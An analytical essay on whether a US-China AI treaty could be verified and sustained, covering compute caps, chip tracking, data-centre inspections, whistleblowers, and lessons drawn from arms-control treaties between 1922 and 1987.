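In Gan's game, a country that falls behind loses its share of control but keeps the full value of survival. Chinese leaders might expect worse from an American government with overwhelmingly better AI, such as an ultimatum over Taiwan or an attempt to end Party rule. That fear could make China's threat to resume racing credible again. If China expects a quarter of control either way, an additional loss of just over 0.2 points from waiting would be enough to do so. The game also leaves out the risk that China would strike first out of fear, because neither government can attack the other.

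The game also leaves out companies and countries outside the treaty, and false alarms that might end it by mistake. It covers only one round of decisions, and governments that expected to renew an agreement many times might cooperate more readily than Gan's numbers imply. He treats monitoring only as an expense, but a government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres would also worry about what else they might learn. No evidence supports the figure of 27 points.

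## Whether either side could check that the other complies

In Gan's model, governments can choose any rate of detecting violations if they accept the cost, but real inspectors have only the methods that engineers have built, which work far better for some promises than for others. A record-breaking training run is easier to detect because it needs a building full of chips. Researchers may need only a few chips to invent a better training method, and an army may need no new equipment to let software choose its targets.

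### A rule on military use

The understanding that Bessent described in November, that humans should be involved in military decisions, would be very hard to check before a war. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. Inspectors would have to examine command systems that both armed forces keep secret. Even then, they would learn only how the systems worked on the day of the visit, not how commanders would use them in a crisis.

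Most proposals for verifying AI rules are little help with military models because they rely on detecting large amounts of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a treaty might restrict military models by limiting the weapons data used to train them. But it concedes that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks, and its methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

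A promise about nuclear launches needs less checking because neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep the promise even if the other breaks it. The same isn't true of drones or missile defence, where a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The two militaries could show each other their rules and training manuals, which might help them interpret an accident but wouldn't prove that anyone followed the rules.

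### A cap on large training runs

A cap on training is easier to check, because a run near the frontier occupies thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists and concluded that inspectors would need to know whether the declared data centres did the work their owners reported, whether that work obeyed the cap, whether those data centres did anything else, and whether either country has large data centres that it hasn't declared. Doing three of these checks well would be little use if the fourth were poor, because a government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest one.

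Owners of large clusters would first declare their chips and how they used them. Universities and small companies could be exempt. A list of chips is less sensitive than a record of their use, and Baker and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors would then compare the declarations with the number of chips factories had produced. Only a handful of companies make cutting-edge chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC as examples. Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, using cameras, visits and serial numbers that are hard to fake. The main gap is chips companies have already sold, including the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China.

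Enforcing export controls could serve as practice for verifying a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers ways to confirm where exported chips are, who has them and what they are doing, and rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established. These methods can reveal a violation but can't stop it.

Inspectors at the data centres would count chips and install cameras that reveal tampering. They could also check building plans during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants, to make sure nobody adds hidden rooms. Satellite images and suppliers' records could point to undeclared sites, but Baker and colleagues treat these clues only as supplements, because a determined government could disguise a site or spread its chips among several.

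It is much harder to confirm what the chips have computed. A data centre that answers customers' questions may look from outside like one that is training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues consider several technical solutions:

- The chips themselves could keep signed records of their work. Some already have security features that let outsiders run a test without seeing the model, and Britain's AISI has tried this with Anthropic. But a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and the features in today's AI chips are probably hackable too. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion.
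- Separate devices could record a sample of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors could compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines such a device but offers only a schematic design. Recording all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around them.
- Sensors could measure how much electricity the chips use, to see whether the declared work accounts for it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers recorded the current in an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use and unrelated work, and hid some training inside declared use. An experiment of this kind is a long way from a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who wants to deceive the inspectors.
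- Inspectors could rerun random parts of a declared training run to see whether they get roughly the same result. They would do this on a small cluster that both countries guard. The inspecting country would supply the chips, and the inspected country would control what information left the building.

Intelligence agencies, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers would help cross-check all of this. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies instead of its own inspectors. A secret AI project would also be hard to hide if it needed as many people as a public one. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. As AI takes over more research, however, a project may need fewer people, leaving fewer who might reveal it.

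| Step | In use today | Pilots and experiments | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Declarations of weapons and materials under other treaties | None between the two countries | A joint register of large clusters |
| Tracing production | Export licences and sales records | Location checks on exported chips | Tracking sampled chips from factory to destruction |
| Inspecting data centres | Security cameras, satellite images, remote video | None under an AI treaty | Visits by the other country's inspectors |
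| Confirming what chips computed | Basic security features in chips | Confidential model tests, current measurements, partial reruns | Secure chips, full network recording, jointly guarded clusters |
| Cross-checking | Spying, interviews, rewards for whistleblowers | None specific to an AI treaty | Regular private contact between inspectors and laboratory staff |

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, three technical and three that rely on people, and conclude that governments could eventually be confident of catching large violations. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and worked independently of the others, the six together would have an 88 percent chance. The three that rely on people, which are closest to ready, would together have a 66 percent chance. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens more than one of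 those three, so their real combined chance could be much lower.

Baker and colleagues don't think verification could hold back any fixed level of capability indefinitely, because training keeps getting more efficient. They see it as a way to find out about the newest capabilities in time to prepare defences. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a less demanding treaty that would allow large training runs if the two countries declared them in advance and let monitors observe them. Such a treaty would give each country warning of the other's progress. It would also be easier to accept, unless one country believed that a lead could bring lasting dominance and so preferred to surprise the other.

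### A limit on research

Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on research that would make AI more capable. Such a ban is hard to enforce because the research can require very little computing power. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world.

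Inspectors could check compliance more easily at known laboratories than at hidden ones. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could search a laboratory's code for forbidden experiments and report only suspicious results, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to check that the laboratory had submitted all its code and that nobody had fooled the AI.

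Inspectors could also make secret discoveries harder to use. Many methods that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually have to test them on a big cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, they could ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This would stop a secret team from using declared data centres, but it couldn't stop a team with enough hidden chips.

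Scher would rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers to find secret teams. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. That guess assumes humans still do the research, whereas a secret project with capable AI models would need chips but hardly any researchers. Scher remains unsure how well governments could verify a ban.

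### Why inspections can be dangerous to accept

Verification poses a security problem as well as a technical one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the other country can exploit what it learns in an attack or an arms race. In the paper's mathematical model, each treaty has a minimum level of monitoring that would deter cheating and a maximum that the inspected country could safely allow. If the minimum is above the maximum, no treaty is possible, even if both countries would benefit from one.

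The minimum inspection needed to detect cheating rises when a country could cheat quickly, gain a lot by it or disguise it as civilian work. The maximum a country will accept falls when the inspected sites contain other secrets. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. By 1996, Saddam Hussein had no weapons to hide and had suspended his weapons programmes, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

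The treaty that Reagan signed in 1987 shows how negotiators can make compliance checkable while limiting what inspectors learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two countries settled on limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the forbidden type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. For AI, the equivalent would be a device that reported only whether a training run had exceeded the cap.

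Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections carried no such danger, a treaty would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because a country could always allow enough access to convince the other side that it was complying. This is plausible for warships and missiles, but much less so for AI research that uses eight chips, which inspectors might miss even with complete access.

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added a theory that Daley applies to AI. They argue that the prospects for limiting a technology depend on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Warships are easy to recognise, so intelligence agencies can count them without inspections. A nuclear fuel plant can serve a power station or a bomb, but it has few other connections to the armed forces or the economy,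 so governments have let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe think limits are least likely to work when a technology is widespread and its uses are hard to tell apart, and they expect both to be true of military AI.

Their pessimism fits model weights better than chips, because people can copy a finished model and put it to any use. Under a cap on all large training runs, inspectors would have to tell large runs from everything else, but not military runs from civilian ones. The chips are still used throughout the economy, however, and an inspector who checks a cluster might learn about the companies and spy agencies that share it. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology.

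Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how they use such technologies instead of whether they have them. That would avoid intrusive inspections, but a government might discover a violation only after the damage was done.

### What each country would want to hide

American companies would object most to checks on what their chips compute. Their training methods and model weights are worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who passed either to a Chinese competitor could save it months of work. The companies have less reason to hide how many chips they own, since they announce most of their largest data centres.

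For China, the chip count could be the bigger problem. If Epoch AI is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Declaring those chips would help Washington trace the smugglers, but leaving them out would break the treaty from the start. A full count would also show American planners how short of chips China was and where to strike if they ever decided to sabotage its data centres. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars for a similar reason. The head of its navy ministry didn't want other countries to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

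Interviews and whistleblower channels would also be harder for Beijing to accept, because they would give foreigners private contact with Chinese engineers. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this, since each inspection reveals more about a closed country than about one with a free press and privately owned laboratories, where much of the relevant information is already public.

Americans would therefore want inspectors to count everything and look inside as little as possible. China might accept some checks on declared training runs but resist a full count. A compromise could include an amnesty for smuggled chips and a promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls. Washington would have to convince Beijing that it would keep that promise, and Congress might see the compromise as a reward for smuggling.

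Better technology won't necessarily make compliance easier to check. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. Daley adds that AI could infer a laboratory's schedule of experiments from harmless-looking records, including ones that inspectors collected years earlier. He describes a vicious circle in which a country shares less because it fears spying, critics become doubtful and demand more access, and their demand makes the fear worse.

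### Would America comply while China cheated?

Dodge and Hochberg expect American institutions to make cheating impossible and Chinese ones to make it easy. They add that a country obeying a treaty stops learning about the technology it covers, while a cheater keeps learning.

Ratifying a treaty would not guarantee that American law enforced it. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008 that courts can't enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress can also override a treaty with a later law. When it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Baker and colleagues note that some American AI companies have already fallen short of voluntary safety commitments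 and suppressed whistleblowers, though a law with penalties would be harder to ignore.

Still, America's failures have mostly been public. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, 11 years after the deadline, and international inspectors watched the work. It left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002 after giving notice. China has more reason to worry that a future president will abandon an AI treaty than that an American laboratory will secretly break one.

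China has a mixed record of complying with international agreements. It has admitted chemical weapons inspectors, and it ended its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. But it rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, and in 2018 American officials accused it of breaking the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking. The State Department has also questioned China's compliance with the chemical and biological weapons conventions. These cases are a good reason not to rely on China's word in an AI treaty, though they don't show that it would certainly cheat.

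The strongest evidence for Dodge and Hochberg comes from the Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after it joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only when scientists defected years later. By contrast, American satellites spotted a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, while still under construction, and Moscow eventually admitted that it violated the missile defence treaty and agreed to dismantle it. Frontier data centres are easier to detect, like the radar, than small research teams, which can be hidden much as the weapons laboratories were.

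China would probably also have fewer whistleblowers, because an engineer who reported a secret project there would risk a long prison sentence. The methods closest to ready would therefore work worst in China, and the technical methods that might make up for this are mostly unfinished.

### How much detection is enough

Dodge and Hochberg say that meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary. If they mean certainty, they are probably right, but Gan's example showed that a treaty doesn't need certainty. Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating successfully and lose *L* if its rival caught it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 50 percent if the gain and loss are equal and 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss. Leaders who think that superintelligence would let them dominate the world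 would put the gain very high, so only near-certain detection would deter them.

Inspectors would also have to catch a secret training run early. If they find it after the model is finished, it may be too late, because the model's owner can copy it and move it elsewhere. With a 10 percent chance of discovering the run each month, inspectors would have a 34 percent chance of catching it within four months and a 72 percent chance within a year.

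Governments would still disagree about how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how often they would mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but they couldn't tell either government how much risk to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents treating any imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify the treaty. He recommends that American and Chinese scientists test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions.

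Even prompt detection won't deter a country that expects no response, as Germany's open violations of the Treaty of Versailles showed. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that governments first ask for an explanation, then demand closer inspections, and then require the suspect data centre to pause. If the violation is clear, they could impose sanctions, cut off chips, resume their own development or, at the extreme, attack the project. Against a nuclear power, resuming development is probably the most believable threat. Each country would have to keep chips and engineers ready to do so, and the other might mistake this for preparing to cheat.

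What spies discover may also be hard to act on. If the only evidence of a secret Chinese training run came from an informant inside the project, publishing it could expose the informant, but a president would have trouble persuading allies to impose sanctions without making it public.

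## What earlier treaties show about limits that favoured the stronger side

Even if inspectors can check a treaty, both governments need a reason to sign it and stay in it. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) identifies three purposes that governments have pursued through arms control, each based on a belief about what causes wars. People who blame arms manufacturers and their political allies want *disarmament*, which would weaken those groups as well as reduce the number of weapons. People who blame weapons that favour whoever strikes first want *stability*, which means limiting those weapons and allowing others. People who blame aggressive governments want *advantage*, which means terms that keep peaceful countries stronger than dangerous ones.

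*Competitive Arms Control* (Maurer, 2022) argues that Richard Nixon's government entered nuclear talks with Moscow partly to steer the competition towards weapons that Americans built better. Maurer, a historian of the Cold War, doesn't dismiss seeking advantage in this way as a cynical ploy, because a peaceful country's superior strength may deter an aggressive one. An American who says that limits on AI would preserve America's lead is also arguing for advantage.

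A treaty that favours one side still needs the rival's agreement. Maurer suggests that the rival might agree because it misjudges the terms, or because its leader is weak at home and needs a success. The two countries might also gain in different places, or make different bets about the future. The naval treaty of 1922 suggests that a country may also accept second place if it expects to fall further behind without a treaty.

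### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 limited the total weight of each country's capital ships, the largest warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. All three stopped building new battleships for ten years. The treaty left Japan with ten capital ships and the United States with 18, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, and Japan abandoned another 14 that it had begun or planned.

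America's real lead was in money and shipyards. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that a limit on both fleets could help Japan because the Americans would have to shrink theirs. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States also promised not to fortify Guam or the Philippines any further, while Japan accepted a similar restriction on many of its own islands. Without strong forward bases, the larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan.

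Each government could therefore tell its people that it had done well. Americans heard about peace and lower taxes, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1. But some American naval experts thought Japan had won, and one called the argument over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim (*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, 1922, Teaching American History).

Many Japanese officers considered only the ratio. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition on the naval staff throughout the 1920s, when relations looked calm from outside. The dispute became violent after the 1930 London treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its negotiators then asked for the same ceiling for all three navies, which the Americans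 refused because their fleet had two oceans to defend. The Japanese walked out of the talks in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

Resentment of the ratio only partly explains the withdrawal. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that the navy had sound strategic reasons to oppose the limits by the mid-1930s, but that a healthy government would have overruled it in favour of diplomacy. Japan's civilian leaders had too little control over their armed forces to do so. The army had already conquered Manchuria in 1931 without their permission.

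The treaty probably served the United States well while it lasted. For years Congress didn't fund a fleet as large as the treaty allowed, so without the limits Japan might have come closer to equality in battleships. American confidence made the treaty's end worse. The Los Angeles Times greeted the Japanese walkout with "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and that race ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor.

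### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In the summer of 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Harry Truman, proposed that a new international authority control nuclear production and research everywhere. Inspectors would make sure that nobody built a bomb in secret. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

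The order of these steps was the main selling point in America. Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure others couldn't arm themselves. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up such weapons.

Moscow objected to this order and to the voting rules. The authority would decide by majority vote, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the United States could count on a majority. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first destroy their bombs and then work out controls. He rejected the American plan on 24 July. The United States was testing bombs at Bikini Atoll at the time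 and exploded one the next day.

*The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes the Baruch Plan as one of several American attempts to freeze the nuclear race while the US was ahead, and judges them "simply too transparent". But a fairer plan might have failed too, since Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* (University of Maryland Digital Archive) indicate that he and his foreign minister didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

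American officials also disagreed about how long their lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned in September 1944 that it would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They saw this as a reason to seek an international agreement early. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years, which would have left the United States time to wait for better terms. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

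### The Limited Test Ban, 1963

The Eisenhower administration tried to stop nuclear tests while the Soviet Union had less of the test data needed to make warheads small enough for missiles than the United States did. According to Maurer, Moscow agreed only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing. Before that agreement, in October 1961, Soviet scientists exploded the largest bomb in history.

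According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his demand for a ban on all nuclear tests in July 1963, which ended the dispute over inspections. American, British and Soviet negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with the same rules for all parties.

President John F. Kennedy told the public that a limited ban was much safer than an unlimited arms race, an argument for stability in Maurer's terms. But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" and that the treaty would maintain that superiority, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*.

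Even critics of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty mostly agreed that America was ahead. Time reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, opposed the treaty because he doubted that the United States "can or would maintain" its superiority under it. One supporter told the Senate, in a speech included in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), that only one witness, the physicist Edward Teller, had denied American superiority.

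In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had said that the Soviet Union must not have a militarily important lead in nuclear technology when the treaty took effect, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. In return for their support, they then asked the government to run an energetic underground testing programme, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and get better at detecting Soviet ones. Kennedy promised all four safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

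The Soviet government heard American officials boast of their superiority and ratified the 1963 test ban treaty anyway. Khrushchev had little reason to mind, because the treaty didn't stop him from building more missiles or testing underground. Underground tests became more frequent after 1963, so the ban did more to protect public health than to slow the arms race.

China saw the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as an attempt to keep it from getting a bomb. On 31 July 1963, before the formal signing, the Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud by which three nuclear powers hoped to keep their monopoly. It had some reason for suspicion, since Kennedy had told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would help to limit China's nuclear programme. China has never joined the treaty, which is still in force. It exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964 and continued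 atmospheric testing until 1980.

### SALT I, 1972

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, and the United States had stopped adding to its own. In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year agreement capping long-range missile launchers and a treaty limiting missile defences.

The 1972 SALT I interim agreement let the Soviet Union keep 1,607 land-based missile launchers and 740 on submarines, while the United States kept 1,054 and 656. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) shows why the White House still expected to come out ahead. American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and Article IV let both countries modernise their missiles (text reprinted by the National Academies). Nixon had told his military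 chiefs in 1971, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves." His deputy security adviser counted about 5,900 American warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that America would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year SALT I agreement, even if the Soviets developed multiple-warhead missiles too. A White House colleague had warned that most Americans would ask why the Soviets could have more missiles. Voters could easily compare numbers of launchers, but the American advantage in warheads was harder to explain. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted Moscow, got Congress to ask that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

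That advantage soon shrank. The Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so each could eventually carry more warheads. Some American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. Their forecasts proved too high, but the fear they caused made it harder for later presidents to win support for arms control.

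Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Both governments proposed bans on multiple warheads in 1970. The American version would have banned tests, which the United States had already begun, and required inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet version would have stopped production but let Soviet engineers keep testing until they caught up. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about what would happen once both countries had the technology.

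The treaty on missile defences was a more successful attempt to gain an advantage. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviets could build. He wanted 12 sites, but the Senate passed the first part of the plan in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird then decided to hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would fund for the United States. When senators later seemed willing to pay for more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and the final treaty allowed each country two.

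In Maurer's account, Laird's side still got much of what it wanted, because the treaty let research continue and let either country withdraw. American diplomats who thought missile defences were dangerous got strict limits at once, while the hawks got time to develop better technology. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to deploy that technology. The treaty had lasted 30 years by then, although some of its American negotiators had meant it to be temporary.

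### The INF Treaty, 1987

The last case began with the Soviet Union ahead. In 1976 it started to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel them if Moscow scrapped its own, a proposal known as the zero option. The Los Angeles Times article *Ends Define Means as Candidates Battle Over Who Won Missile Debate* recalled in 1988 that many liberals had called it a sham, because the Soviets would have to give up real missiles in return for ones that NATO hadn't yet deployed.

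The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

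The INF Treaty applied the same rule to both sides, but the Soviets had to give up more missiles. It also left out missiles on ships and aircraft, where Maurer thinks the Americans were stronger. Reagan presented the treaty to the public as the end of a whole class of weapons. George Shultz, his secretary of state, also pointed out that it didn't limit American aircraft. Gorbachev saw it as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons.

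Historians still disagree about why Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. George H. W. Bush gave the Republican explanation in 1992, saying his side had chosen "peace through strength" over a nuclear freeze "and it worked". The historian John Lewis Gaddis takes a similar view. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* says that Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor who accepted the missiles despite huge protests, credited NATO's 1979 decision with opening the way to German reunification.

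There is good evidence that the American missiles mattered. The Soviets believed that one of them, the Pershing II, could destroy their leadership with almost no warning, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". The chance to have it removed gave Moscow a reason to sign that it hadn't had in 1981. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, the Soviet government agreed to return to talks even though the missiles that had prompted its walkout were still arriving.

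Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, rejects the Republican explanation and gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit. He points out that Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues denied that American power had frightened them into a deal. Their denials aren't conclusive, since few politicians admit to giving in to threats. But one of those colleagues, the ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, wrote that Reagan's hostility had hardened Moscow's position.

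Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, attribute the INF Treaty mainly to changes in Moscow. Soviet military planners had concluded in the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe, but they couldn't say so openly until Gorbachev became leader. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and he came to trust Reagan more after meeting him.

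The final breakthrough is hard to explain by American pressure, because Gorbachev gave way as his fear of Reagan's plan for missile defences in space faded. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he insisted that any deal also limit this plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative. An American participant in the talks recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) that Gorbachev had seemed to drop this condition before the summit. He dropped it for good on 28 February 1987. By then, Soviet scientists had helped convince him that the plan wouldn't work, and an adviser had argued that he should sign quickly if he wanted a larger treaty while Reagan was in office.

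Gorbachev then gave up the Oka, a new missile whose tested range of 400 kilometres was too short for the treaty to cover. His generals objected, and the defence minister called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister. He could overrule his armed forces, unlike Japan's civilian leaders in the 1930s.

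Pressure and the change of leader together best explain why Gorbachev accepted the zero option. NATO's missiles were a threat he wanted removed, but his two predecessors had faced them too and never accepted those terms. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the type it banned.

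### What the cases support

| Agreement | Did strength bring a deal? | How equal were the terms? | How long did they last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, Japan feared that America would outbuild it | Openly unequal, with a concession to Japan on bases | Nearly 15 years |
| Baruch Plan | No, the Soviet Union built its own bomb | America would disarm last | Never took effect |
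| Limited Test Ban | Not clearly, Moscow agreed after it had caught up | Equal rules | Still in force |
| SALT I missile cap | In part, both countries wanted to limit costs | More Soviet launchers, more American warheads | Five years, though the Soviets began to close the warhead gap after two |
| INF Treaty | In part, after four years and a change of leader | Equal rules, larger Soviet cuts | 31 years |

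The naval treaty best supports the claim that strength leads to a deal. The INF Treaty supports a weaker claim, that pressure helps if the rival's leader already wants to settle. The Baruch Plan is evidence against the original claim, because American superiority was never greater than in 1946, yet it only made Stalin hurry to build his own bomb.

The cases better support the view that openly unequal terms don't last. Moscow refused the Baruch Plan, Japan left the naval treaty when it couldn't get equality, and the Pentagon failed to get four defence sites to the Soviets' one. The agreements that lasted longest applied the same rules to both countries, even when one of them expected to benefit more. Five cases can't prove a general rule. Fifteen years might be long enough for an AI treaty meant only to buy time for safety research, but it would be a poor result for anyone who had promised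 permanent American dominance.

The differences between AI and ships or missiles mostly make unequal limits harder to keep. Battleships took years to build and everyone could count them, so a ratio could hold for a decade. America's lead in AI is a matter of months, and much of it depends on methods that Chinese engineers can copy. A treaty that limited only chips would also push both countries towards better algorithms, just as the missile cap pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards more warheads.

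By 1972, when Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I, a country with fewer missiles could still destroy its enemy, so Moscow and Washington could accept some inequality. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would let America disarm them, their position would look more like Stalin's in 1946, when only America had the atomic bomb.

The naval limits saved Japan money that it badly needed. A cap on AI would deny China the commercial benefits of stronger models, so China would have less reason than Japan had to accept limits that favoured the other side.

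Of the earlier treaties, the INF Treaty best fits "peace through strength", but it required the United States to give up the weapons that had frightened Moscow. To repeat that bargain, Washington would have to offer real limits on the American models and data centres that most worry Beijing. Advocates of a freeze to lock in America's lead are promising voters that the United States would keep those models and data centres.

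## How talk of strength and dominance affects ratification and bargaining

An American president who signed an AI treaty with China would have to defend it to the Senate, and Chinese leaders would hear that defense. Promising lasting American dominance would address senators' concern about whether the treaty kept America strong, but it would also confirm any suspicion in Beijing that the treaty was meant to keep China weak.

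Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this kind of negotiation a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and with his own legislature, officials and voters at another, and a sensible move at one table can be a blunder at the other. Putnam called all the agreements a country would ratify its *win-set*, and two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

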